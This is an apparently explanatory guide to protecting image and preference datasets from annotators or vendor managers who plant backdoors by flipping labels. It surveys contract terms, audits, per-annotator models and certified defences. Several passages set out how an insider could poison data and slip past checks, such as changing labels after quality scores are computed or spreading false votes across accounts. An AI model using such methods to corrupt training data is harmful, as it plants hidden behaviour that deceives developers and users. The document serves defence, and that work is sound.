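Its main practical guarantee covers people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the rest. Zhang and colleagues write that detecting arbitrary strategies may require checking many answers against the correct ones. An annotator who plants a backdoor reads the questions and answers nearly all of them honestly, so they would score about as well as their honest colleagues.

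## Set terms for a vendor that runs its own checks

Agreement statistics and reliability models need the annotators' original answers. A vendor that runs its own checks may deliver only one final label per picture and a short quality report. This arrangement can work well against careless annotators, because the vendor also wants to find bad work, but it gives no protection if a manager at the vendor plants the backdoor.

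### A true quality report on a false file

Suppose a vendor has three honest annotators label each of 50,000 pictures. They agree with one another, score 98% on the vendor's gold questions and label nearly all of the 5,000 trucks correctly. A manager then changes 500 of the truck labels to "deer" in the finished file. The quality report is still accurate about the annotators' work, but it doesn't reflect the manager's changes because the vendor's software calculated the figures before he made them.

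FLIP's search for useful false labels works best for someone who can change any label, as this manager can. The manager may also assign the work, hold the gold answers and calculate the agreement scores, and can use each of these powers to help an accomplice.

| Vendor's check | What a dishonest manager can do | What the requester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per item | Put accomplices, or one person's several accounts, on the same items | Every vote, with an identifier for the person who cast it |
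| Gold questions | Give accomplices the answers, or keep gold out of the targeted group | Gold that the vendor cannot recognise |
| Agreement score | Calculate it before changing the labels, or invent it | The original answers, to recalculate it |
| Review | Review the targeted items personally, or change them afterwards | Both versions of every changed label |
| Annotator ratings | Promote an accomplice to reviewer | Ratings that the requester calculates itself |

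A lone manager seems a more likely attacker than a whole company, because the company would risk all its contracts. Chen and colleagues did, however, assume a dishonest labelling company in their experiments. A lone manager has to get past the colleagues who run the servers and keep the records. If those colleagues join the attack, the vendor can forge any record it delivers, and the requester needs evidence from outside the vendor.

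### Get the original answers

The most useful term requires the vendor to deliver every annotator's original answer, with the time and a pseudonymous identifier that stays the same throughout the project. The requester can then recalculate the majority vote and compare it with the delivered label. In the example, the requester would find 500 trucks that annotators labeled "truck" but that are labeled "deer" in the final file. The requester could also count each annotator's labels within a class and look for pairs who make the same mistakes.

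The vendor can easily produce this because it already has the data, but it may resist showing how many people actually worked on each item. The term fails if the manager also changes the votes. Winning the vote on 500 trucks takes 1,000 false votes. Spread evenly across 100 annotators who cast 1,500 votes each, that is only ten false votes per person, too few to make anyone look suspicious. A vendor can also list one person under several identifiers.

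The requester can make forgery harder by running the labelling tool on its own server, so that it receives each answer as soon as the annotator gives it. A manager at the vendor could then no longer rewrite answers unnoticed, but could still tell annotators what to answer or log in as one of them. The requester would also have to pay for the tool and support the people who use it.

If the vendor keeps its own tool, the contract can require a change log. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the NSA and partner agencies, recommends a signed, append-only ledger, in which old entries cannot be altered. This should stop any single party from changing data undetected. The guidance also recommends that whoever revises a dataset, including data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, sign the revision digitally. In the example, the log would show one person's signature on 500 changes from "truck"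 to "deer".

A log like this requires extra software and a digital key for everyone who can edit. It doesn't expose an annotator who enters "deer" as the original label, because nobody has changed anything. A manager might also borrow a colleague's key, and a vendor that holds all the keys and the only copy of the log could rewrite it.

The requester can detect later changes to the log with little effort if the vendor sends it a cryptographic hash of the log each evening. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the vendor rewrote Monday's entries on Friday, they would no longer match the hash it sent on Monday. The hash doesn't reveal entries that were false when the vendor first wrote them.

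### Keep some gold questions secret from the vendor

The requester can also mix its own gold questions into the pictures it sends and keep the answers from the vendor. It scores the delivered labels, so the test covers reviewers and managers as well as annotators. An expert has to label the gold pictures, and the requester pays the vendor's usual price for each one. The vendor still needs its own gold questions to train annotators and dismiss bad ones.

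Secret gold needs to be targeted like any other gold, because a random sample of 200 pictures would include only about two of the 500 altered trucks.

It is also hard to keep secret which pictures are gold. A vendor that disputes its score will ask which pictures it got wrong, and it can recognise any the requester shows it afterwards. The requester can report only the total score, or use fresh gold for each batch. It should also avoid gold pictures whose file names, sizes or sources differ from the rest of the batch.

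### Divide the power inside the vendor

A 2025 standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, bars the same person from labelling and reviewing within one task. A contract can include the same rule, so that annotators cannot approve their own false labels. If the vendor supplies identifiers for annotators and reviewers, the requester can check whether it follows the rule. The rule is easy to follow at a large vendor but harder for work in a rare language with only a few qualified people.

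Separating the roles does not help if the reviewer is the attacker, or if someone changes the label after the review. The standard partly deals with this by requiring another check of every corrected label. A requester should insist that the vendor also recheck late changes by managers, and that whoever does the second check did not make the change.

Any limit on one person's share of the labels should also apply to everyone who can change them. Suppose no one may set or change more than 5% of the labels, overall or within a class. A dishonest reviewer then has at most 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures to work with, far less than the 20% share at which FLIP had already lost most of its power. But to have every picture reviewed once, the vendor needs at least 20 reviewers in total and at least 20 people qualified for each class. If the vendor doesn't have enough qualified people for a class, the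 requester could split that class between vendors. False identifiers defeat this limit, just as rented accounts defeat a platform's limits.

The contract should also require the vendor to name each subcontractor before the subcontractor starts work, and to bind it to the same terms. The requester then knows which companies can set labels, and whether two of its vendors use the same subcontractor. In return, the vendor cannot add people as quickly. This term depends heavily on the vendor's honesty, because labels from an undeclared subcontractor look like any others. A right to inspect payroll records helps, but someone who has rented an annotator's account will not appear in them.

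### Have a second vendor relabel a hidden sample

A second vendor can supply evidence that the first vendor can't edit. After the first vendor delivers all 50,000 labels, the requester picks 2,000 of the pictures at random and has the second vendor label them without seeing the first vendor's answers. Because the sample is chosen after delivery, nobody at the first vendor can know which labels will be checked. Announcing the check in advance may deter an attacker.

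The table assumes ten equally common classes and two vendors who are each 98% accurate, with honest errors spread evenly over the classes. In the last column, the manager has relabeled 500 trucks as "deer".

| In the 2,000 shared pictures | First vendor honest | 500 trucks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered trucks | 0 | about 20 |
| Disagreements of any kind | about 79 | about 98 |
| Overall agreement | 96.0% | 95.1% |
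| First vendor "deer", second vendor "truck" | about 1 | about 20 |

Overall agreement falls by only one point, which could mean that the first vendor is a little less careful than the requester hoped. The last row is much harder to explain as carelessness. The requester gets this evidence by ordering 4% more labels.

If the manager changes only 50 trucks, the same sample would contain about two of them, too few to distinguish from honest mistakes. But all 50 would be among the roughly 5,050 pictures labelled "deer", so the requester could send a random 1,000 of those to the second vendor. That vendor would call about 14 of them "truck", compared with about four if the first vendor were honest. This takes only 2% more labels, but the requester has to guess the target label. Checking 1,000 pictures from each of the ten classes would take 10,000 labels, a fifth of the original order.

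An overlap is far less useful for preference labels. Suppose two honest vendors would agree on 70% of comparisons, but a manager at one of them reverses 212 out of 42,500, enough to corrupt the reward model in Rando and Tramèr's tests. A sample of 2,000 would include about ten of the reversed comparisons and raise the expected number of disagreements from 600 to 604, while chance typically moves that number by about 20. If the reversed comparisons share an odd word, the vendors will disagree on about 70% of them instead of 30%. To detect this, the requester would have to examine the comparisons containing that word separately, and would probably need a larger sample.

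The check also fails if both vendors make the same mistake. They may use the same subcontractor or chatbot, or work from instructions that the first vendor wrote. The requester should therefore send its own copy of the instructions to the second vendor. Using a second company also adds another place where confidential data could leak. A disagreement doesn't show which vendor is wrong, so the requester has to look at the disputed pictures itself before it accuses anyone.

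### What official texts ask for

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45674, comes closest to these terms. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and is recommended, not mandatory. It lists data poisoning among the threats to annotation and divides the staff into annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors. People who did not work on a batch must check a random sample of it. For every correction, the vendor must record the original and corrected labels, who entered each one, and when.

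These duties fall mainly on the organisation that runs the annotation, here the vendor, and all four kinds of staff work under it. SAMR says requesters can use the standard when they inspect or accept data, but most of the inspections in the standard consist of reading records that the vendor supplies. One inspection is more independent because the inspector performs some typical actions in the labelling tool and checks that the log records them accurately. A requester could easily do the same.

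The final 2025 text also separates roles less strictly than the earlier draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final text separates only labelling from review, so a reviewer could also arbitrate a dispute about their own decision.

Many of the standard's other checks concern quality and forbidden content. The draft's translators note that it counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. The vendor must discard a batch of labels meant to make a model's answers safer if more than 5% of the labels fail the check. A manager who reverses 0.5% of the comparisons would stay far below that limit even if the reviewers caught every one. The reviewers would then correct the labels but might never ask why they were wrong.

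American guidance covers deliberate attacks more directly but annotation work in less detail. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the labels. They describe label flipping as effective for an attacker with that control. To reduce the risk, they suggest access controls, data checks, and records of where the data came from and any changes to it. Access controls keep outsiders away but wouldn't stop the manager in the example, who already has permission to open the file.

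Vassilev and colleagues also describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack discovered in a finished model back to the training examples that caused it. With stable identifiers, a requester could then trace those examples to the people who labelled them. Their NIST document is voluntary and sets no terms for annotation vendors.

The NSA guidance treats suppliers as a possible source of attack, warning that third-party data may be inaccurate "either unintentionally or through malicious intent". It tells buyers to verify a dataset before taking it in and to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. But if a manager plants a backdoor without telling the colleague who signs the certificate, that colleague could sign it in good faith. The guidance does not discuss annotators as attackers, although its advice on signed revisions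 would help to identify a malicious annotator.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its two relevant articles cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official text of the first, *Article 10*, lists annotation and labelling among the processes that need proper data governance. It requires datasets to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and developers to look for harmful biases. A deliberately false label is an error, but the article does not address an annotator who plants one and hides it.

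The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand deliberate attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against attacks that manipulate the training data. A vendor under contract is authorised to set labels, so a lawyer could argue that the first requirement does not cover an attack by the vendor's manager. The second requirement does not specify who the attacker must be, and a cautious requester would read it as including vendors.

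Neither article applies to these systems yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The law has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards first. Until the obligations apply, a requester has to get most of its protection from the contract.

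### Does review make the threat implausible?

In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) call it "implausible" that attackers could tamper with the labels in self-driving car data. They argue that labels from crowdworkers and vendors pass through review stages designed to flag any that don't match the scene, and that companies that label their own data tightly control the process.

Parsons and Li's own attack does not change the labels. The attacker puts a small object on some cars in scenes recorded by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Annotators correctly label them as cars, and the model learns to treat the object as a sign of a car. It may then mistake a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the object for a car. In a simulation on existing recordings, the attack worked 73% of the time on one detector with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They have not yet shown that it works with a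 physical object.

Their argument is strong when the attacker is an ordinary annotator. A truck labelled "deer" is wrong, and an honest reviewer who sees it will correct it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise call attacks with correct labels more realistic and consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. The real cases they list involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware detector that kept learning from what outsiders sent them, and none involves a paid annotator.

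But Parsons and Li do not consider who does the reviewing. At the companies Rädsch and colleagues studied, the vendor's own quality staff did it. If a reviewer there changes "truck" to "deer", nobody after them is expected to catch the change. Labelling in-house means fewer people can do this, but some still can. And if the label is a preference between two answers, even an honest reviewer may see nothing inconsistent about it.

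Parsons and Li suggest that their attacker might add the doctored scenes to the training set by compromising the channel that distributes a third party's dataset. This also creates a tension within the paper, because someone who can add scenes there may well be able to alter the labels stored with them.

Quality checks are much more trustworthy when the requester, or a company with no ties to the vendor, reviews the final labels. A requester that relies on the vendor's review should at least ask who can still change a label after final approval.

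## Audit the delivered labels before training

The requester can check the delivered file before training on it, whatever the vendor has agreed to. The cheapest way is to group the pictures by assigned label and have someone outside the vendor look at a sample from each group.

Sorting by label helps because false labels tend to collect in one group. FLIP is a program that searches for the false labels most useful to a backdoor. In the attack that Dey and Islam repeated, it changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, 1,209 of them to "deer". CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 real deer, so an inspector who checked 100 pictures labelled "deer" would find about 19 errors.

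A random sample of 100 pictures from the whole dataset would contain only about three of the false labels. If honest annotators mislabel 2% of pictures, the inspector would find about five errors instead of two, and that difference could be due to chance. The table assumes that "deer" makes up about 80% of the false labels in the attack with 500 and all of them in the attack with 50.

| False labels in the dataset | Expected in 100 random pictures | Expected in 100 labelled "deer" |
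|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3 | 19 |
| 500 | 1 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1 |

The requester doesn't know the target label, so it has to sample every class. It could start with 20 pictures from each of the ten classes, then inspect 80 more from any class with two or more errors. With 1,500 false "deer" labels, about four of the first 20 pictures in that class would be mislabeled, and the chance of finding at least two is 92%. A class with only honest errors would reach two about 6% of the time. The requester would inspect about 320 pictures on average.

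A large random sample also works if the inspector counts errors separately for each label. Among 1,000 random pictures, about 124 would be labelled "deer", 24 of them wrongly. Sampling by label takes fewer inspections and makes sure someone looks at the rare classes.

Much of this saving disappears when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, checking 20 pictures from each takes 20,000 inspections, and a budget of 1,000 inspections covers only one picture per class. The requester then has to pick the labels that an outsider would profit from, as it does for gold questions.

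Sampling by label also depends on the false labels sharing a target. In the attack that made dogs look like cats, 1,499 of the 1,500 false labels were "cat", but Dey and Islam point out that FLIP doesn't guarantee such concentration. In multi-label work, an annotator who leaves "traffic light" off a picture's list creates no group of wrong labels to sample, so the inspector would have to search the pictures without that label.

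Subjective labels are even harder to audit. Suppose an inspector disagrees with 25% of honest "toxic" labels. If 7% of the labels were deliberately false, the inspector would disagree with about 28 in a sample of 100, and the difference could easily be chance. Sorting by label doesn't help with preference data, because which answer is A and which is B is usually arbitrary.

### Compare each picture with similar ones

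A computer can check every label by comparing the pictures' features, which are lists of numbers produced by an image network. Similar pictures get similar features. A neighbour check finds the 20 pictures most similar to each one and counts how many have a different label. A truck labelled "deer" should stand out because most of its neighbours are labelled "truck". An averaging check calculates the average features for each label and finds pictures whose features are closer to another label's average than to their own label's.

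The results depend heavily on which network supplies the features. Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on the dog-to-cat attack several times, changing only the network. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Network that supplies the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
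| Trained on the suspect labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

Training a network on the suspect labels teaches it the errors. It moves the mislabelled dogs closer to the cats, so their nearest neighbours become cats and the false labels look right. The last row shows that the same network did very well when it learned from correct labels, so the problem isn't that this type of network produces poor features. A requester can't use that version, because it requires the correct labels that the audit is meant to check for.

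The audit uses DINOv2, a public image network, without training it further on the requester's data, so the false labels cannot distort its features.

Dey and Islam also tried training a model on the delivered labels and removing those the model fits worst. To catch 90% of the false labels, they had to discard 14,382 correctly labelled pictures in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack, compared with 69 and 2,082 when they used the averaging check with DINOv2.

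### What the audit stopped and what it cost

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures, retrained the model and tested the backdoor again. They compared the averaging check with SPECTRE, an older defence that searches each class for an unusual group of pictures. SPECTRE uses features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Jha and colleagues, who created FLIP, had recommended SPECTRE as a defence against it.

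| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Averaging check | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Averaging check | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

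The averaging check eliminated the truck-to-deer backdoor and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. It only weakened the dog-to-cat backdoor. The model still classified nearly a quarter of triggered dogs as cats, compared with about 6% for a model trained on correct labels. The car-to-truck and cat-to-dog attacks also still succeeded about 25% of the time.

The difference probably comes from how similar the classes are. Dey and Islam counted how many pictures in each source class an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most neighbours. No trucks could be relabelled as deer this way, but 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats. The count doesn't predict how much of a backdoor will survive, because the three attacks with counts of 72, 82 and 265 all ended at about the same success rate. Dey and Islam tested only one pair with a count of zero, so it is unclear whether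 the audit works as well for other dissimilar classes.

SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class. In the truck-to-deer attack, this caught over 90% of the false labels but also removed 8,555 correctly labelled pictures. The averaging check removed only 69 correctly labelled pictures, but Dey and Islam chose its cut-off for that comparison knowing which labels were false. For the retraining test, they used a cut-off that a requester could set, and the check deleted 2,981 pictures. Only 1,500 labels were false, so at least 1,481 of the deleted pictures had correct labels. The check still removed far fewer correctly labelled pictures than SPECTRE did.

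SPECTRE deletes fewer pictures if the requester already knows the target label. In the dog-to-cat attack, it could then catch 83% of the false labels while deleting 1,739 correctly labelled pictures. The averaging check caught 90% but deleted 2,082. A requester who finds a suspicious class by inspecting samples could therefore run SPECTRE on that class alone.

The averaging check also takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Including the final training run, it took about 8% longer than training the model once. SPECTRE took about twice as long as one training run, because the requester first has to train a model on the suspect labels.

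### Why a higher detection score can mislead

Dey and Islam found that choosing the audit with the higher AUROC can leave a requester with a more effective backdoor. They compared the averaging check with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, using each to delete 2,728 pictures from the dog-to-cat dataset. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951. But after retraining, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% with the averaging check.

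AUROC reflects the order of all 50,000 pictures, but the requester deletes only the few thousand most suspicious. A method can score well by ranking most false labels in the top tenth, even if it ranks thousands of correct labels above them. A score that gives most weight to the top of the list would have rated the averaging check higher here. In a few other comparisons, even such a score gave the better rating to the audit that left the stronger backdoor, but attack success differed by only about three percentage points, little more than the variation between training runs.

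It is therefore better to judge an audit by the retrained model, but a requester can't measure how well a backdoor works without knowing its trigger. The requester can instead plant a known backdoor in a separate dataset with trusted labels, then compare how well it still works in models retrained after each audit.

All these results come from one dataset of small pictures, one type of model, one trigger and attacks with 1,500 false labels. They don't show whether the audit would stop an attack with 50 false labels. DINOv2 also handles pictures like those in CIFAR-10 unusually well, and can classify 96.3% of them correctly using only the labels of their nearest neighbours. Its features may be much less useful for medical scans or satellite images. An attacker who knows which check the requester uses can choose false labels that partly evade it.

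### Train a separate model for each annotator

Audit results are easier to interpret if the vendor supplies annotator identifiers. Suppose the audit flags 3% of correct labels and 90% of false ones. An honest annotator who correctly labelled 500 pictures "deer" would have about 15 of them flagged. Someone who also labelled 50 trucks "deer" would have about 60 flagged.

Identifiers also make it possible to limit an attacker's influence without finding the attacker. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes training one model per contributor, using that person's labels and everyone else's pictures without labels. The models then vote on each new picture. A false label directly affects only one model, and the others can outvote it.

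In the experiments, each dataset was divided among five contributors who had no pictures in common. Between one and three were attackers, each with 10% of the data. They put a trigger on every picture they had and gave it their target label. With one attacker, an ordinary model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data classified 12.3% of triggered pictures correctly, while the five voting models got 93.4% right. With three attackers, the voting models still got about 92.5% right.

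A careful malicious annotator would be harder to outvote than the attackers in these experiments, who mislabelled nearly everything, so their models would have been poor at ordinary pictures too. The attackers also had different target labels. If three of the five contributors had shared a target, they could have won the vote. The attackers altered the pictures as well as the labels, so the experiments don't directly test an annotator who can change only labels, although the same reasoning should apply.

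Most projects have more annotators, each with less data. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, the average annotator judged 20 to 30 comparisons, far too few to train a useful model. The requester would have to combine annotators into larger groups. Voting also can't protect a class that only one specialist labels, because none of the other models has learned it.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in federated learning, where contributors train a shared model without pooling their data. Defences applied during training often had limited effect when contributors' data differed greatly or many contributors were malicious.

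### Retrain without one annotator's labels

A simpler test is to train an ordinary model twice, with and without one annotator's labels. If the model does better on trusted test data without those labels, the requester removes them. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed this method for data from different devices or user accounts.

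A requester without trusted test data has to test on some of the delivered labels, so it should remove the suspect's labels from the test set as well as the training set. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing the false data from the training set alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the false labels still in the test set made correct answers look like mistakes. Removing the false data from both sets raised the accuracy to 93%.

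Baracaldo and colleagues designed the test for attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely affects. To look for a backdoor, the requester should compare the two models' answers on small groups of pictures, such as trucks with ladders. If the model calls ladder trucks "deer" only when trained on one annotator's labels, the requester has good reason to examine those labels. This comparison can miss a trigger that doesn't appear in the test pictures, such as FLIP's stripes.

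Two models can also differ by chance, so the requester needs to repeat the training. A training run took Dey and Islam about 56 minutes, so leaving out each of 100 annotators once would take nearly four days on the same hardware. The requester could instead leave out ten annotators at a time, then test the members of the most suspicious group individually. That would take about 20 runs instead of 100, not counting repeats.

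Removing honest work can also make the model less accurate. In one simulation with 10% of the devices compromised, the model was 83.4% accurate after the defence removed the sources it classified as harmful, compared with 85.8% with no defence.

### Guarantees that count annotators or labels

For some voting systems, a requester can calculate how many malicious contributors a prediction can withstand. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), organisations each train a model on their own data, and the models vote. If the winning label gets a votes and the runner-up gets b, the result is safe from any t malicious contributors, where

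t = (a − b) / 2, rounded up, minus 1

Suppose 20 models vote on a picture, 16 for "truck" and four for "deer". Five malicious contributors cannot change the result, however many false labels each supplies. A sixth could produce a tie.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on handwritten 1s and 7s, divided among 20 contributors. When they trained one model on everyone's data, a single malicious contributor could plant a backdoor that worked every time. With separate models, the backdoor never worked when nine or fewer contributors were malicious.

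The protection was much weaker on CIFAR-10 with ten contributors. The voting models classified 62.8% of pictures correctly, compared with about 65% for a single model trained on all the data. Accuracy fell to 51.9% when the system had to tolerate any one malicious contributor, and to 39.8% for any two. Models trained on small shares of a difficult dataset disagree more often, so attackers have a smaller voting margin to overcome.

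Another type of guarantee is based on the number of false labels instead of the number of people. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) divide the data among several models without looking at the labels. Earlier methods assumed that one false label could change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many it would take, which gives a stronger guarantee when there are only a few models.

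With ten models on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test pictures were guaranteed to stay correctly classified with up to 219 false labels. With 1,000 models, the figure fell to 173. A single model trained on the whole dataset still had some guaranteed accuracy with 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the data. The calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks and approximate for real ones.

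A guarantee that holds for up to 219 false labels covers 50 planted labels, whether they come from one account or 50, but it doesn't cover 500 planted by one annotator. A guarantee that holds for up to a set number of malicious annotators does cover those 500, but it fails if the 50 labels come from more accounts than that number.

Training many models also makes each prediction slower. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes training one shared model instead. Each training step calculates a separate adjustment from each source's data, then combines them with a rule that limits the effect of extreme ones. This would let the requester keep annotators separate during training without running a vote afterwards.

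### When one person holds many accounts

Methods that rely on annotator identifiers become weaker if one person has several accounts. Suppose an attacker has ten of 100 accounts and plants 50 false labels through each. Removing one account leaves 450 false labels, so the backdoor may survive, and models trained with and without that account's labels may behave almost identically. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work.

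In a system like SafeNet, an attacker's ten accounts count as ten malicious contributors if each account has its own model. Combining accounts at random can increase the attacker's influence. If the requester sorts the 100 accounts into 20 groups of five and trains one model per group, the attacker's ten accounts will reach about eight groups on average. The attacker could then influence 40% of the votes with a tenth of the accounts, and a prediction would be safe only if at least 19 of the 20 models agreed.

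If the requester knew that the ten accounts were linked, it could put them all in two groups, and a vote of 13 to 7 would then be safe from that attacker. Before dividing the data, the requester should look for devices, payment details and unusual mistakes that accounts share. It should also remove linked accounts together when it runs the retraining test. Wrongly linking two honest annotators does little harm when the requester divides the data, because it only affects which model learns from their labels.

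### What to do about a suspicious finding

A requester can protect its model without first proving that anyone acted maliciously. It should keep suspicious labels out of training while it investigates, and save the original file and the records of who changed each label. If the labels turn out to be correct, the requester can put them back.

The next step is to have other annotators relabel the suspicious pictures without seeing the original labels. The requester should mix in ordinary pictures so that the new annotators don't know which ones it suspects. Relabelling is especially important for rare classes. If one specialist labelled all 400 pictures of a road sign, deleting that person's work would remove the sign from the dataset. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, but suggest relabelling as a possible improvement.

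If the new labels confirm a pattern, the requester should check the rest of the annotator's work, any linked accounts, and other labels that passed through the same reviewer. If the requester has already trained a model on the false labels, it should train a new one from scratch on the corrected data, because training the old model further might leave the backdoor in place.

Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a strange mistake by a model already in use. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that starts from such a mistake and repeatedly discards groups of training examples that did not contribute to it. In tests on six types of attack, over 98.4% of the examples that remained were malicious, and they included over 96.8% of all the malicious examples. The method needs an input that has set off the backdoor. In every test, the attackers could also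 alter the training examples themselves, which annotators usually cannot do.

Shan and colleagues warn that errors in such tracing can lead to false accusations. If the program flagged 1,500 examples with 98.4% accuracy, about 24 would be flagged by mistake. An annotator who labeled only one or two of the 1,500 may have done nothing wrong.

False accusations are even more likely when a requester screens a whole workforce. Suppose one annotator in 1,000 is planting a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of attackers but flags 1% of honest annotators. Among 10,000 annotators, it would flag nine attackers and about 100 honest people.

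Before accusing anyone, the requester should check whether the annotator chose the false label or a reviewer introduced it later. It should also read the instructions the annotator saw, check whether the annotator received unusually difficult pictures, and ask them to explain some of their choices. It can mix new pictures of the same kind into the annotator's ordinary work to see whether the pattern continues. Meanwhile, it should still pay the annotator for completed work.

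If the errors come from confusion, the annotator may need only clearer instructions. Accusing an annotator of sabotage requires much stronger evidence, such as original answers, unchanged by anyone else, that label ordinary trucks correctly but repeatedly label trucks with ladders "deer".
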